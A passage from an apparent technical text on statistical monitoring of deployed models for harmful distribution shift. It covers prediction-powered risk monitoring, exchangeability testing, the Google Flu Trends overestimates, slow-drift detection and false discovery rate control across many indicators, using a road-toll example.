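*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires a few true outcomes at every step and uses them to correct a larger number of guesses. Suppose software estimates from number plates that 10% of exemptions are fraudulent. Inspectors check a small random sample and find 12% fraud where the software had estimated 9%. The corrected estimate for all cars is $10 + (12 - 9) = 13\%$. This estimate is right on average however bad the software is, so the guarantee on false alarms needs no assumption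 about the quality of the guesses. But the inspected cars must be a fair sample of current traffic. If the outcomes that arrive first are unusual, as with borrowers who default in the first month, the correction will be wrong.

The gain in speed was modest. An image classifier's error rate passed its limit at step 600. Using one true outcome and 15 guesses per step, the method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when it used only the true outcomes. A method that used no outcomes never raised it. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guesses and 530 without them. Better guesses helped, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that poor ones can make detection slower than ignoring them. The experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a safety system.

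Both methods test the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then doubles to 20%, the average takes another full year to reach 15%. A city could start a new average every month, but it would have to divide its allowance for false alarms among the months.

### Why social data break the assumption

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for bottles of wine in random order, but not for social data, which are seasonal and similar from one day to the next. Suppose the city's software underestimates traffic every December. Through the first December, every error ranks in the upper half, and a bettor who joined on the first of the month has more than 1,000 dollars after 18 days. The alarm correctly indicates that the errors were not exchangeable, but this was already known. The proof may still hold, because it allows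 for up to 5,000 cars an hour in any month. Ville's inequality does not prevent such alarms, because it limits false alarms only when the data are exchangeable.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the proof's assumption about drivers was wrong from the start, the errors may still be exchangeable because nothing has changed. Exchangeability is neither necessary nor sufficient for the safety proof to hold, so testing for it does not show the city whether the proof holds.

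Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches, to avoid rejecting exchangeability for irrelevant reasons. For example, shuffling the days within each week prevents differences between Mondays and Sundays from causing a rejection, but the data can't be tested until the week ends, and seasonal differences can still cause one.

### Testing residuals or the assumption itself

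One reply is to remove the predictable patterns first and test what remains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, notes that a test that scores each observation by a trained model's error can detect when those errors depart from their typical behaviour. If the forecast already accounts for season, weather, holidays and the previous day's traffic, the remaining errors may be close to exchangeable. But the city would need several years of data to estimate seasonal effects, and a new toll system doesn't have that much.

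The forecasting model must also stay fixed during the test. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the exchangeability assumption when the model under test keeps learning and produces its own scores. Software that retrains every week may make smaller errors in June than in January even if drivers behave as before. After an alarm, the city still doesn't know whether drivers have left the proved range or its model of the seasons was poor.

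A better reply is to bet directly against the assumption that the proof uses. *The Premise Is the Problem* points out that similar betting methods can test hypotheses other than exchangeability. The queue proof needs at most 3,800 cars an hour to arrive at a toll of 6 dollars. Counters sometimes miss cars or count them twice, so the city would test whether the expected count is at most 3,800. Each time the system charges 6 dollars and $x$ cars an hour arrive, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

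$$\frac{x}{3{,}800},$$

which is the bet that Ram and Ramdas use for bounded data, with the largest stake they allow. If the assumption is true, this multiplier averages at most 1, whatever happened on earlier days. Ville's cap therefore holds even if the data are seasonal and each day resembles the last. The test needs no record of normal behaviour, so it can also reveal a model that was wrong from the start.

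This approach requires the designers to state the assumption as a limit on something the city can measure. The bettor also loses wealth in quiet periods. If only 3,000 cars an hour arrive on a summer evening, the bettor loses 21%. It can avoid many of these losses by betting only on weekday mornings, as long as it makes that choice before the count. New bettors can join as before.

Getting enough data is the harder problem. If 4,100 cars an hour now arrive whenever the toll is 6 dollars, the queue can no longer shrink, and a bettor who starts with 1 dollar needs 61 observations to reach 100 dollars. A system that charges 6 dollars for a quarter of an hour each week would take 14 months to collect them.

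## Why the errors of Google Flu Trends were recognised late

A wrong model can stay in use even when there is plenty of data to test it. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how much flu was going round. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure a week or two after each estimate, so anyone could compare the two. Even so, the estimates ran too high for almost a year and a half before the problem became widely known.

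### The model and its first failure

The CDC collects weekly reports from clinics on the share of patients who have a fever with a cough or sore throat. Google's engineers wanted to estimate this share sooner. From the 50 million most common US search queries, they chose the 45 whose frequency had best tracked the CDC's figures. They added up these queries' share of all searches and fitted a simple equation to estimate the share of patients from this total.

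Google's engineers had 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to fit. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence, or only because they are seasonal too. Searches for high school basketball were among the 100 best matches, since the basketball season overlaps with the flu season. The engineers left that query out, but others they kept may have tracked winter more than flu.

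The model at first matched the official figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 in the season that Google had held back for testing, according to *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends* (Winstein, 2013). Google launched the service in November 2008, and swine flu arrived the following spring. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports a correlation of 0.29 in the first wave of the pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that the model registered only 3% of the extra illness in the official data.

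Cook and colleagues found that nearly half of the model's search volume came from queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and that people searched for these less than the model assumed. They could not establish exactly why. In September 2009 Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. Most of the new model's search volume concerned the symptoms of flu itself. It followed the second wave closely, and Google promised to update it every year.

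### The run of overestimates

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was already 65% above the CDC's figure. The errors were much worse the next winter. The figures below come from Google's own account, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues).

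| Week beginning | CDC figure (% of doctor visits) | Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 |

The official flu rate peaked before the end of 2012, but Google's estimate kept rising for three more weeks. Keith Winstein, a graduate student at MIT, told the Boston radio station WBUR that it was too soon to tell whether Google was wrong or just early (*More On Google Flu Trends*, 15 January 2013). But by the end of the month he had drawn a chart titled *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*. *Nature* reported the error on 13 February, about 77 weeks after the run of overestimates began.

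Repairing the model took even longer. Google announced a revised model in October 2013, but its estimates were too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks. In 2014 Google redesigned the model to use the CDC's figures as the season went on. In August 2015 Google closed the public site and offered, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), to support outside research institutions instead. The announcement did not mention accuracy as a reason for the closure.

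### Why nobody acted sooner

The best evidence comes from Google's engineers. Copeland and colleagues write that they evaluated the model after each flu season but did not update it after 2009, because it had performed well. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, writes that they ran it through each season without using the CDC's new data, but also that Google retrained it once a year. Copeland and colleagues' earlier account is more likely to be right about the updates, since *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists no revision between 2009 and August 2013.

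The review after the winter of 2011–12 changed nothing, partly because of how Google measured success. Copeland and colleagues say that the main measures were the timing of the season's start and peak, and that the number of cases was generally secondary. They also give errors in percentage points. The largest before the 2012–13 season was 1.13 points, in the first week of 2012, when the CDC reported 1.74% and Google estimated 2.86%. Lazer and colleagues describe the same error as 65% of the CDC's figure. It looked small in percentage points because flu was so uncommon that winter.

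Correlation, the other common measure, does not detect this kind of error, because a model that always doubles the true figure is perfectly correlated with it. For 2012–13, Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates explained 90% of the weekly variation in the official figures but put the season's extra illness at 268% of the official total. They also found a warning sign in one of Google's preferred measures. In 2011–12, the estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did. It is unclear whether anyone at Google calculated this at the time.

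Google had an automatic monitor that removed sudden spikes in searches. Its designers knew that most spikes caused by news lasted three to seven days, and built it to catch those. It did not check for a rise that lasted all season.

Other explanations are conjecture. The winter of 2011–12 was mild, so perhaps no health official made a decision that a wrong estimate could have made worse. People expected Google to detect flu before the CDC did, so they may have read a high estimate as an early warning. Winstein raised that possibility in January 2013, but there is no evidence that anyone reasoned this way a year earlier. Winstein, an outsider to the company, also says in his slides that he understood Google to prefer not to retrain a model that still performed well, and to value an index independent of the CDC's.

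### What a simple detector could have done

Someone could have monitored Google Flu Trends by recording only whether each estimate was too high or too low. A sound model's estimates should be too high about half the time, and a CUSUM could be used to detect a rise in that share to 70%. Each overestimate would add $\ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336$ to the CUSUM's running total, and each underestimate would subtract $\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.511$.

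Estimates were in fact too high in 92.6% of weeks, so the total would have grown each week by an average of

$$0.926 \times 0.336 - 0.074 \times 0.511 \approx 0.274.$$

To allow at most one false alarm per 520 weeks, or ten years, the threshold can be set at $\ln 520 = 6.25$. The alarm then comes after about

$$\frac{6.25}{0.274} \approx 23 \text{ weeks},$$

at the end of January 2012. The reporting lag adds a little to this. The CDC released its first figures six days after the end of each week, and the final figures were ready two to three weeks after the end of the week at the earliest. The alarm would therefore have come in February 2012, a year before the *Nature* report.

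This calculation assumes that each week's error is independent of the last. Lazer and colleagues found that the real errors were autocorrelated, so an overestimate one week made another more likely the next. With such errors, even a model that is right on average will sometimes overestimate for many weeks in a row by chance. By an approximate calculation, if a sound model's error keeps the same sign from one week to the next four times in five, a threshold of 6.25 would give a false alarm about every four years. Raising the threshold to about 9.2 restores the rate of one false alarm every ten years, but delays the real alarm to about 34 weeks. If the sign persists nine times in ten, keeping that rate delays the real alarm to about 55 weeks.

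| Chance that a sound model's error keeps its sign | Weeks to the alarm | Date, before reporting lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent weeks) | 23 | January 2012 |
| 80% | 34 | April 2012 |
| 90% | 55 | September 2012 |

All of these dates fall before the disastrous winter. But Winstein refers to a decision in the summer of 2012 not to retrain the model, and an alarm in September would have come too late to change it. Nobody has published how persistent the signs of the errors were while the model was sound, so the correct row is unknown. The 92.6% is an average over two years, and the share may have been lower in the first months. A count of overestimates also doesn't show whether a bias is trivial or serious, so someone would still have had to look at the errors and notice that some exceeded 60%.

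### The dispute over the cause

Copeland and colleagues attribute the model's error to heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which they think worried people who were not ill and led them to search for flu. Their one good piece of evidence that publicity can have this effect is from 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it rose immediately. For the winter of 2012–13 they offer a chart in which news coverage and the model's error rise together.

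Lazer and colleagues find the explanation based on news coverage weak. They doubt that there was more coverage in 2012–13 than during bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009, when the 2009 model did relatively well. Google's chart appears to contain no news data from before 2010, so it can't be used to compare these periods. News coverage also doesn't explain the large relative errors of the previous winter.

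"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes the errors at least partly to Google's own changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google said it had begun to suggest related searches, which could lead someone who had typed a general query about flu to also search for treatments. In February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could increase flu searches even if no more people had flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the model's errors.

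The June 2011 change came two months before the run of overestimates began, so it fits the timing better than the news does. But the evidence is only a correlation. Google never published its full list of queries, so outsiders could not check which had changed. Changes to search may also have produced the steady bias, with the news adding to it in the worst winter.

On either account, Flu Trends is an imperfect example of performative drift, which is change that the deployed system itself causes. Hardly anyone searched for flu because of what Flu Trends had estimated. People were responding to news reports or to a different Google product, and would probably have done the same without Flu Trends. Its estimates may have contributed to some of the alarming coverage, but nobody has measured that. Flu Trends also differs from a verified social model in that it had no safety proof and controlled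 nothing, but both assume that people will go on behaving as they did in the data.

### Were the errors overstated?

Kandula and Shaman argue that critics judged Google too harshly. Most earlier studies compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which officials did not have at the time either. For the week of 30 December 2012, for example, the CDC first reported 4.3% and later raised this to 4.65%. A fairer test measures both Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures against the final ones. Leaving out 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, a modest gap for an estimate available almost a week sooner. But in 2012–13 it was 33 times as large, so revisions to the CDC's figures explain very little of that season's widely reported failure.

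Kandula and Shaman also show that a simple correction would have removed most of the error in 2012–13. For each week, they used a standard statistical model to adjust Google's new estimate based on how its recent estimates compared with the CDC's recent figures. They put the reduction in error at 80%, but in their detailed results the mean squared error falls from 5.75 to 0.62, a reduction of 89%. Estimates based on the CDC data alone had an even lower error that season, 0.43, though the corrected Google estimates were more accurate in most other seasons.

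An even simpler correction was possible before the season began. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, ignored the level of Google's estimate and used only its change from one week to the next:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = C_{i-1}\left(1 + 0.65\,\frac{G_i - G_{i-1}}{G_{i-1}}\right),$$

where $G_i$ is Google's estimate for week $i$ and $C_{i-1}$ is the CDC's first figure for the week before. In the week of 30 December, Google's estimate rose by 9%, from 7.9% to 8.6%. The CDC's figure for the previous week was 5.6%, so the corrected estimate is 5.9%. That is still above the final 4.65%, but much closer than 8.6%. When Martin and colleagues used only data from 2010 to 2012, they got 0.66 instead of 0.65, so Google could have applied almost the same formula in advance.

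Updating the model every year, as promised, would have helped less than correcting its estimates with CDC data. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the old model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the week of 13 January fell only from 10.56% to 8.21%, while the official figure was 4.52%. The corrections worked better because they used the CDC's latest figures every week. A city that rarely charges a 6-dollar toll has no equivalent data on how drivers respond to that price.

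## Slow drift that detectors of sudden change miss

Weekly corrections would have repaired Google Flu Trends, but they can also hide slow drift from a safety monitor. If a model keeps adjusting to the latest data, its errors stay small even while people's behaviour moves far from where it started.

In the toll example, suppose that households across the river gradually move to the city side to avoid the charge. Those who care most about price leave first, and the people who take over their houses mind the toll less. The number of cars that would cross a free bridge stays the same, but each dollar of toll keeps fewer of them away. This response starts at 220 cars per dollar and falls by half a car a week, so no week looks much different from the one before. It reaches the proof's lower limit of 200 in week 40 and falls to about 167 by week 107, after which even the 6-dollar toll cannot shrink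 a queue.

### Why the early evidence is weak

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines a drift by its start and end points. In a sudden drift, the two coincide. In a gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist while the share of the new grows. In an incremental drift, a single pattern of behaviour changes continuously. Each house across the river switches from one kind of household to another, which is gradual drift, but the city observes only the total response, which changes continuously.

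Suppose the city's weekly estimates of the response have a standard deviation of 50 cars, so the drift is 0.01 standard deviations a week. In a CUSUM tuned to a sudden fall of half a standard deviation, a weekly estimate counts as evidence of change only if it is more than a quarter of a standard deviation below the old mean. The average estimate takes 25 weeks to fall that far. Until then, most estimates count as evidence against a change, and the CUSUM keeps resetting to zero.

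The best possible delay follows from adding up the information week by week. If the mean moves by $\delta$ each period and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is $i\delta$ from its old value in period $i$, and that period contributes $(i\delta)^2/2\sigma^2$. After $t$ periods the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(i\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\delta^2 t^3}{6\sigma^2}.$$

As with a sudden change, the detector needs a total of about $\ln\gamma$, so

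$$t \approx \left(\frac{6\sigma^2 \ln\gamma}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a week and one false alarm in 520 weeks, this gives a detection delay of 72 weeks. By then behaviour has moved 0.72 standard deviations, and the response has fallen to 184 cars per dollar. Seven-eighths of the evidence arrives in the second half of that period.

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) proves the general rule behind this calculation: when false alarms are rare, no detector's worst-case average delay can be much shorter than the time the expected evidence takes to reach $\ln\gamma$. A drift that accelerates, like an evasion trick spreading by word of mouth, is soon detected. If behaviour instead drifts back towards normal, so that the evidence per period shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the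 total grows too slowly for reliable detection. The detector also has to keep a window of past data, not just CUSUM's running total, because a new observation can make an earlier starting date more likely than the one that previously fitted best.

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) give the cube-root formula in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* and prove that a suitable detector achieves the delay it predicts as false alarms become rare. Their detector tries each possible starting date and weights every observation by its distance from that date, so recent data count most. The window of dates must be longer than the expected delay, so more than 72 weeks for the city. In one of their simulations, ten of 100 sensors drifted. Making the drift nine times faster cut the average delay from 54 periods to 13, close to the 4.3-fold reduction the formula predicts.

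Cao and colleagues also found that a detector built for sudden shifts was almost as fast on slow drift, although it misjudged when the drift had started. The detector estimated the size of the shift from the data, which it compared with a known, fixed starting mean. So the shape of the change may matter less than whether the baseline stays fixed.

### How regular retraining hides drift

Suppose the city's software retrains every week by moving its forecast one-twentieth of the way towards the newest figure. This gives it a memory of about 20 weeks, and its forecast trails behaviour by 20 weeks of drift. The visible gap settles near 0.2 standard deviations and stays there however far drivers move. A gap of 0.2 provides an information rate of 0.02 a week, so the formula for a sudden change gives

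$$\frac{\ln 520}{0.02} \approx 312 \text{ weeks},$$

or six years, against 72 weeks with a fixed baseline.

Retraining delays detection even more when the drift is slower. At a quarter of the speed, a detector with a fixed baseline needs 182 weeks, by which time behaviour has moved only 0.45 standard deviations, less than at the original speed. With retraining, the gap visible to the detector shrinks to 0.05 standard deviations, and the formula gives a detection time of 96 years. A detector that raises a false alarm every ten years would go off by chance long before then.

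Both formulas overstate the delay at this false-alarm rate. If the detector treats weekly errors as independent, a rough numerical calculation for CUSUM gives an average delay of about 50 weeks with the fixed baseline and 105 with retraining, a factor of two rather than four. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 8 weeks with a fixed baseline but about 115 with retraining, so the fixed baseline's advantage grows as the city demands fewer false alarms.

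The drift is still visible after retraining. The software's estimate of the drivers' response falls by half a car a week, lagging the actual response by 20 weeks, so anyone who compares this month's model with the one used in the proof can see the change. The detector misses it because it compares each week's data with a newly retrained model.

### What the reference should be

The monitor's reference therefore has to stay at what the city verified. The forecasting software can retrain at any time, as long as a separate check keeps the original figures. The city has to choose whether to fix the reference at the response it measured when it verified the model (220) or at the limit in the proof (200). The table compares both with the retrained baseline.

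| Reference | Alarm by the formula | Response by then | Rough estimate for CUSUM | Response by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220, as measured | week 72 | 184 | week 50 | 195 |
| 200, the proof's limit | week 112 | 164 | week 90 | 175 |
| Retrained weekly | week 312 | 64 | week 105 | 168 |

Every alarm comes after week 40, when the proof fails. The margin between the proof's limit and real danger gives the city time to act, and by the formula only the first reference raises the alarm before week 107.

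Using 220 causes alarms about harmless change, such as a response that drifts to 205 and stops. Using 200 avoids most of these alarms, but the detector then gathers no useful evidence during the first 40 weeks. Retraining avoids neither problem, since a retrained baseline can also set off an alarm while behaviour moves within the permitted range.

A moving reference is sensible for other purposes. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a monitor that detects drift with a CUSUM and then shifts its baseline to the average of recent errors. In that setting, drift is a nuisance that could be mistaken for a fault. The monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) separates changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes from changes in the inputs alone, which could reduce harmless alarms, but it resets its reference to the latest data after each alarm.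 If the city did that when the response had fallen to 184, the new reference would be behaviour that the proof does not cover.

### Experiments on gradual change

*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) tested a detector designed for slow drift. In each of 30 simulated runs, the mean stayed constant for 25 steps, fell by 0.04 standard deviations per step for 100 steps, then stayed constant again. The detector kept 2,000 candidate histories, each recording whether the mean was steady or drifting and how fast, and favoured those that predicted the next observation well. It raised an alarm when candidates containing a new change outnumbered the rest by 19 to 1, or by 99 to 1 in a stricter version.

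| Detector | Average delay (steps) | Movement by then (standard deviations) | Delay in detecting the end of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne's drift model | 22–23 | 0.9 | 30–36 steps |
| The same method, assuming a jump | 60–65 | 2.4–2.6 | never detected |
| A standard method that re-estimates the mean | 53–61 | 2.1–2.4 | never detected |

The way Browne's test was set up may explain why its result differs from that of Cao and colleagues, who found little difference between the two kinds of detector. Browne's second detector assumed a jump of four standard deviations straight to the final mean, so it treated small movements as no change. The third kept re-estimating the mean, and Browne explains that such methods can gradually lose the original model as they tune it to data from the start of the transition. Browne's own detector was also given information that a city would lack, namely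 the true mean and noise level, and the drift rate to within 10%. Wider limits on the rate made it slower.

An older approach compares a fast average with a slow one. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, used it to monitor a classifier's error rate. The fast average gave 20% of its weight to the newest result, while the slow one weighted all results equally. To test gradual drift, they left two artificial data sets unchanged for 200 observations, then reversed a growing share of the labels over the next 100. Their method kept the classifiers 68–69% accurate on one data set and 82–86% on the other. Another method, which pairs two classifiers, did slightly better (69–70% and 87%), but it needed more computing and offered no way to set the false-alarm rate in advance. These figures are average accuracies over each whole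 data set, so they give only indirect evidence of how quickly the methods detected the drift.

The slow average in this design is also a moving baseline. If drift begins on the first day, an average of all the data so far will always have moved half as far as the data, which lengthens the cube-root delay from 72 weeks to about 114. Ross and colleagues did not expect any of the methods they compared to work well on data that never stop drifting. A new toll system could easily produce such data.

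Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that newer detectors still struggle. In one, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, then inserted artificial changes, 50 times for each combination of data set and type of change. One type changed the labels of some cases but not their inputs, which resembles drivers responding differently to the same toll. On this type, the recall (roughly, the share of changes detected) of ADWIN, a popular detector, fell from 47% when the change was sudden to 27% when it was gradual. It fell even though the detectors had longer to find gradual changes, because an alarm counted at any time during the transition as well as in the usual period afterwards.

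Some methods kept their recall but raised many false alarms. SEED, one of the best overall, reached 59% recall on the gradual version, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. Two other detectors found every gradual change of this type, but 92% of their alarms were false. Cerqueira and colleagues retrained the classifier on every observation while the detectors watched its errors, which probably hid part of the drift. They did not test incremental drift, and their shortest transition lasted 500 observations, equal to nearly ten years of weekly figures for the city.

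*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 data streams and found that none was best on every measure. Most of the streams with gradual drift ranked among the hardest. Performance also depended heavily on the model that the detector monitored. On one gradual stream, the detector DDM missed 40% of the drifts with one learning model and 80% with another, and CUSUM missed between 30% and 60%.

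### Remedies and where they fail

The simplest remedy is to run several detectors at once, one tuned to large jumps and others to smaller, slower movements. If the city runs three detectors and allows one false alarm per detector every 1,560 weeks, the combined rate stays near one in 520 weeks. By the formula, this raises the delay in detecting the slow drift from 72 weeks to only 76. The remedy fails if the longest-term baseline is a moving average, because the baseline then follows the drift. Under this drift, the gap between a plain five-week average and a plain 50-week average levels off at 0.225 standard deviations, and a slower drift leaves a smaller gap.

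Testing for a trend can also detect slow drift, and fitting a line to a long stretch of data works much better than differencing, which means taking the change from each week to the next. Differencing turns a steady drift into a constant shift, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. In simulated aircraft-engine data, Cao and colleagues found that a rise clearly visible in the raw readings almost disappeared after differencing. A fitted line can still miss a drift that has ended. If the household moves stop when the response reaches 180, a test that covers only the past year will eventually show a flat line, although the proof is still invalid.

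Time-limited approval forces a scheduled review even if no alarm has sounded. But a review that averages the year's estimates can miss the drift. At the end of the first year, the true response is 194, but the average of the 52 weekly estimates is about 207, with a standard error of 7 if the weekly errors are independent. A reviewer who relies on that average would probably renew the approval. Fitting a line to the estimates gives 194 for the latest week, but the standard error of about 14 is too large to rule out a response above 200. A year later, the annual average is 181 and the failure is clear, three weeks before the maximum toll stops working.

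Reviews can also repeat the mistake of retraining if each one checks only whether behaviour has changed much since the last. A fall of 26 cars a year may then pass every review. The reference should change only when a new proof covers the new behaviour. With a maximum toll of 8 dollars, for example, the queue proof would hold down to 150 cars per dollar, and the city could then reset its monitor to that limit.

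## Controlling false alarms across many social indicators

Running three detectors on one indicator delays the detection of slow drift by only about four weeks. The delay is much longer for a city that watches hundreds of indicators. Suppose the toll system has spread to 40 roads, and the city tracks five weekly indicators on each: the response per dollar, peak arrivals, new exemptions, shared cars, and cars waiting just short of the toll point. Any of these 200 indicators could be the first to show that drivers have changed their behavior.

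### What 200 detectors do to the false alarm rate

Suppose each indicator has its own detector with an average run length of 520 weeks. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, show that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, and that the shortest of many independent exponential times is also exponential. With 200 independent indicators, the first false alarm therefore comes after an average of 520/200 = 2.6 weeks, which works out to about 20 false alarms a year.

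To restore one false alarm in 520 weeks for the whole set, each detector needs an average run length of 104,000 weeks, or 2,000 years. For a shift of half a standard deviation in one indicator, the detection delay rises from

$$\frac{\ln 520}{0.125} \approx 50 \text{ weeks} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\ln 104{,}000}{0.125} \approx 92 \text{ weeks}.$$

Siegmund's approximation, which is more accurate at these rates, gives 26 and 68 weeks. Either way, watching the other 199 indicators delays the alarm by about 42 weeks.

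### Pooling evidence across indicators

Many independent indicators can also make detection faster. If 200 of them all shifted by half a standard deviation in the same week, a detector that pooled them could raise the alarm within about a week.

Most changes affect only some of the indicators, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Adding up the evidence from all of them then hides the signal from the few that changed in the noise from the rest. One solution is to run a CUSUM for every possible set of affected indicators. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) proves that detectors of this kind come very close to the shortest possible detection delay. But 200 indicators have about $10^{60}$ possible sets, so the city would need a shortcut.

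Xie and Siegmund's shortcut is to guess the share $p$ of indicators that a change affects. For each possible starting date, their detector adds up

$$\sum_{k} \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\ell_k}\right),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the evidence from indicator $k$ since that date, counted as zero if it points the wrong way. With $p = 0.1$, weak evidence of 0.5 adds only 0.06 to the total, while strong evidence of 8 adds 5.7. The formula therefore suppresses most of the noise without having to decide which indicators changed.

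In *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, Chan (2015) refined this approach and compared several detectors on 100 independent data streams. The table shows each detector's average delay when some of the streams shift by one standard deviation, with an average run length of about 5,000 periods before a false alarm.

| Streams that change | Largest single stream | Sum of all CUSUMs | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
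|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Watching for the largest single stream works best when only one stream changes, but Chan's detector is nearly as fast in that case and much faster when many change. Simply summing the CUSUMs delays detection more as the number of streams grows. With 10,000 streams and a change in one, summing took 247 periods to detect the change, against 38 for Chan's detector. Halme and Koivunen found that the advantage of both specialised detectors shrinks when most streams change slightly, and that methods that estimate all the shifts jointly do better in that case.

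A pooled alarm does not show which indicators changed, so the city would have to suspend the tolls on all 40 roads or investigate each one.

### The false discovery rate and why endless monitoring breaks it

If a method flags particular indicators, the city needs to know how far to trust the list. Suppose the method flags $R$ indicators, of which $V$ have not changed. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are false:

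$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, in 1995 for a fixed batch of tests. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes limiting this rate as a way to manage resources, since it permits some false alarms but keeps most alarms worth investigating. Making every test stricter would reduce false alarms but also suppress real anomalies.

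Monitoring has no fixed batch of tests. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, describe methods that use part of an error allowance on each new test and regain some whenever they flag something. After a long period without flags, the thresholds become so strict that the method can hardly flag anything, which researchers call alpha-death. Rebjock and colleagues avoid this by gradually giving old decisions less weight, but their guarantee applies to a version of the false discovery rate that gives recent flags more weight.

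Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose no indicator ever changes. A method with a finite average run length will still raise an alarm eventually, and every indicator it flags will be a false positive. If the city acts on the first alarm, the FDR is 100%, whether the alarm took ten weeks or 10,000. The alternative is a method that might never raise an alarm, such as Huang and Veeravalli's, whose rising threshold makes it slow to detect late changes.

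Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, limit the FDR on each fixed date, even when operators add or remove sensors. But operators act when an alarm sounds, not on a date chosen in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated an older method on 100 streams that never changed. It had about a 5% chance of flagging something on any given date, as its designers intended, but over 400 periods it raised a false alarm in 91% of runs.

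### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose that the permitted error should grow with the expected monitoring time. They call their measure *error over patience*:

$$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup_{\text{change points}}\ \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\mathrm{FDR}(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]},$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the city acts, under any rule that uses only the data so far. If the EOP is at most $\alpha$ and the city acts within $B$ weeks on average, the FDR is at most $\alpha B$. With $\alpha = 1/520$, a city that approves its toll system for one year at a time has an FDR of at most 52/520, or 10%. The same limit guarantees an average run length of at least 520 weeks for the whole set of indicators.

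Their method gives each indicator an *e-detector*, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define as a running total $M_t$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \leq \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$ as long as nothing has changed. The combined wealth of the bettors who each join with a fresh dollar is an example. The observations need not be independent, and nobody has to know their exact distribution. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a weaker condition is enough to guarantee an average run length. The EOP guarantee uses the stronger one because the city may act on an indicator for reasons other than that indicator's own total, such as an alarm on another road.

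Dandapanthula and Ramdas offer two procedures for $K$ indicators. The first, e-d-Bonferroni, flags every indicator whose total reaches $K/\alpha$. For the city this is 200 × 520 = 104,000 dollars, which corresponds to the strict threshold calculated earlier. The second, e-d-BH, ranks the totals from largest to smallest, finds the last rank $r$ at which the total is at least $K/(\alpha r)$, and flags everything down to that rank. Suppose the five largest totals are as follows:

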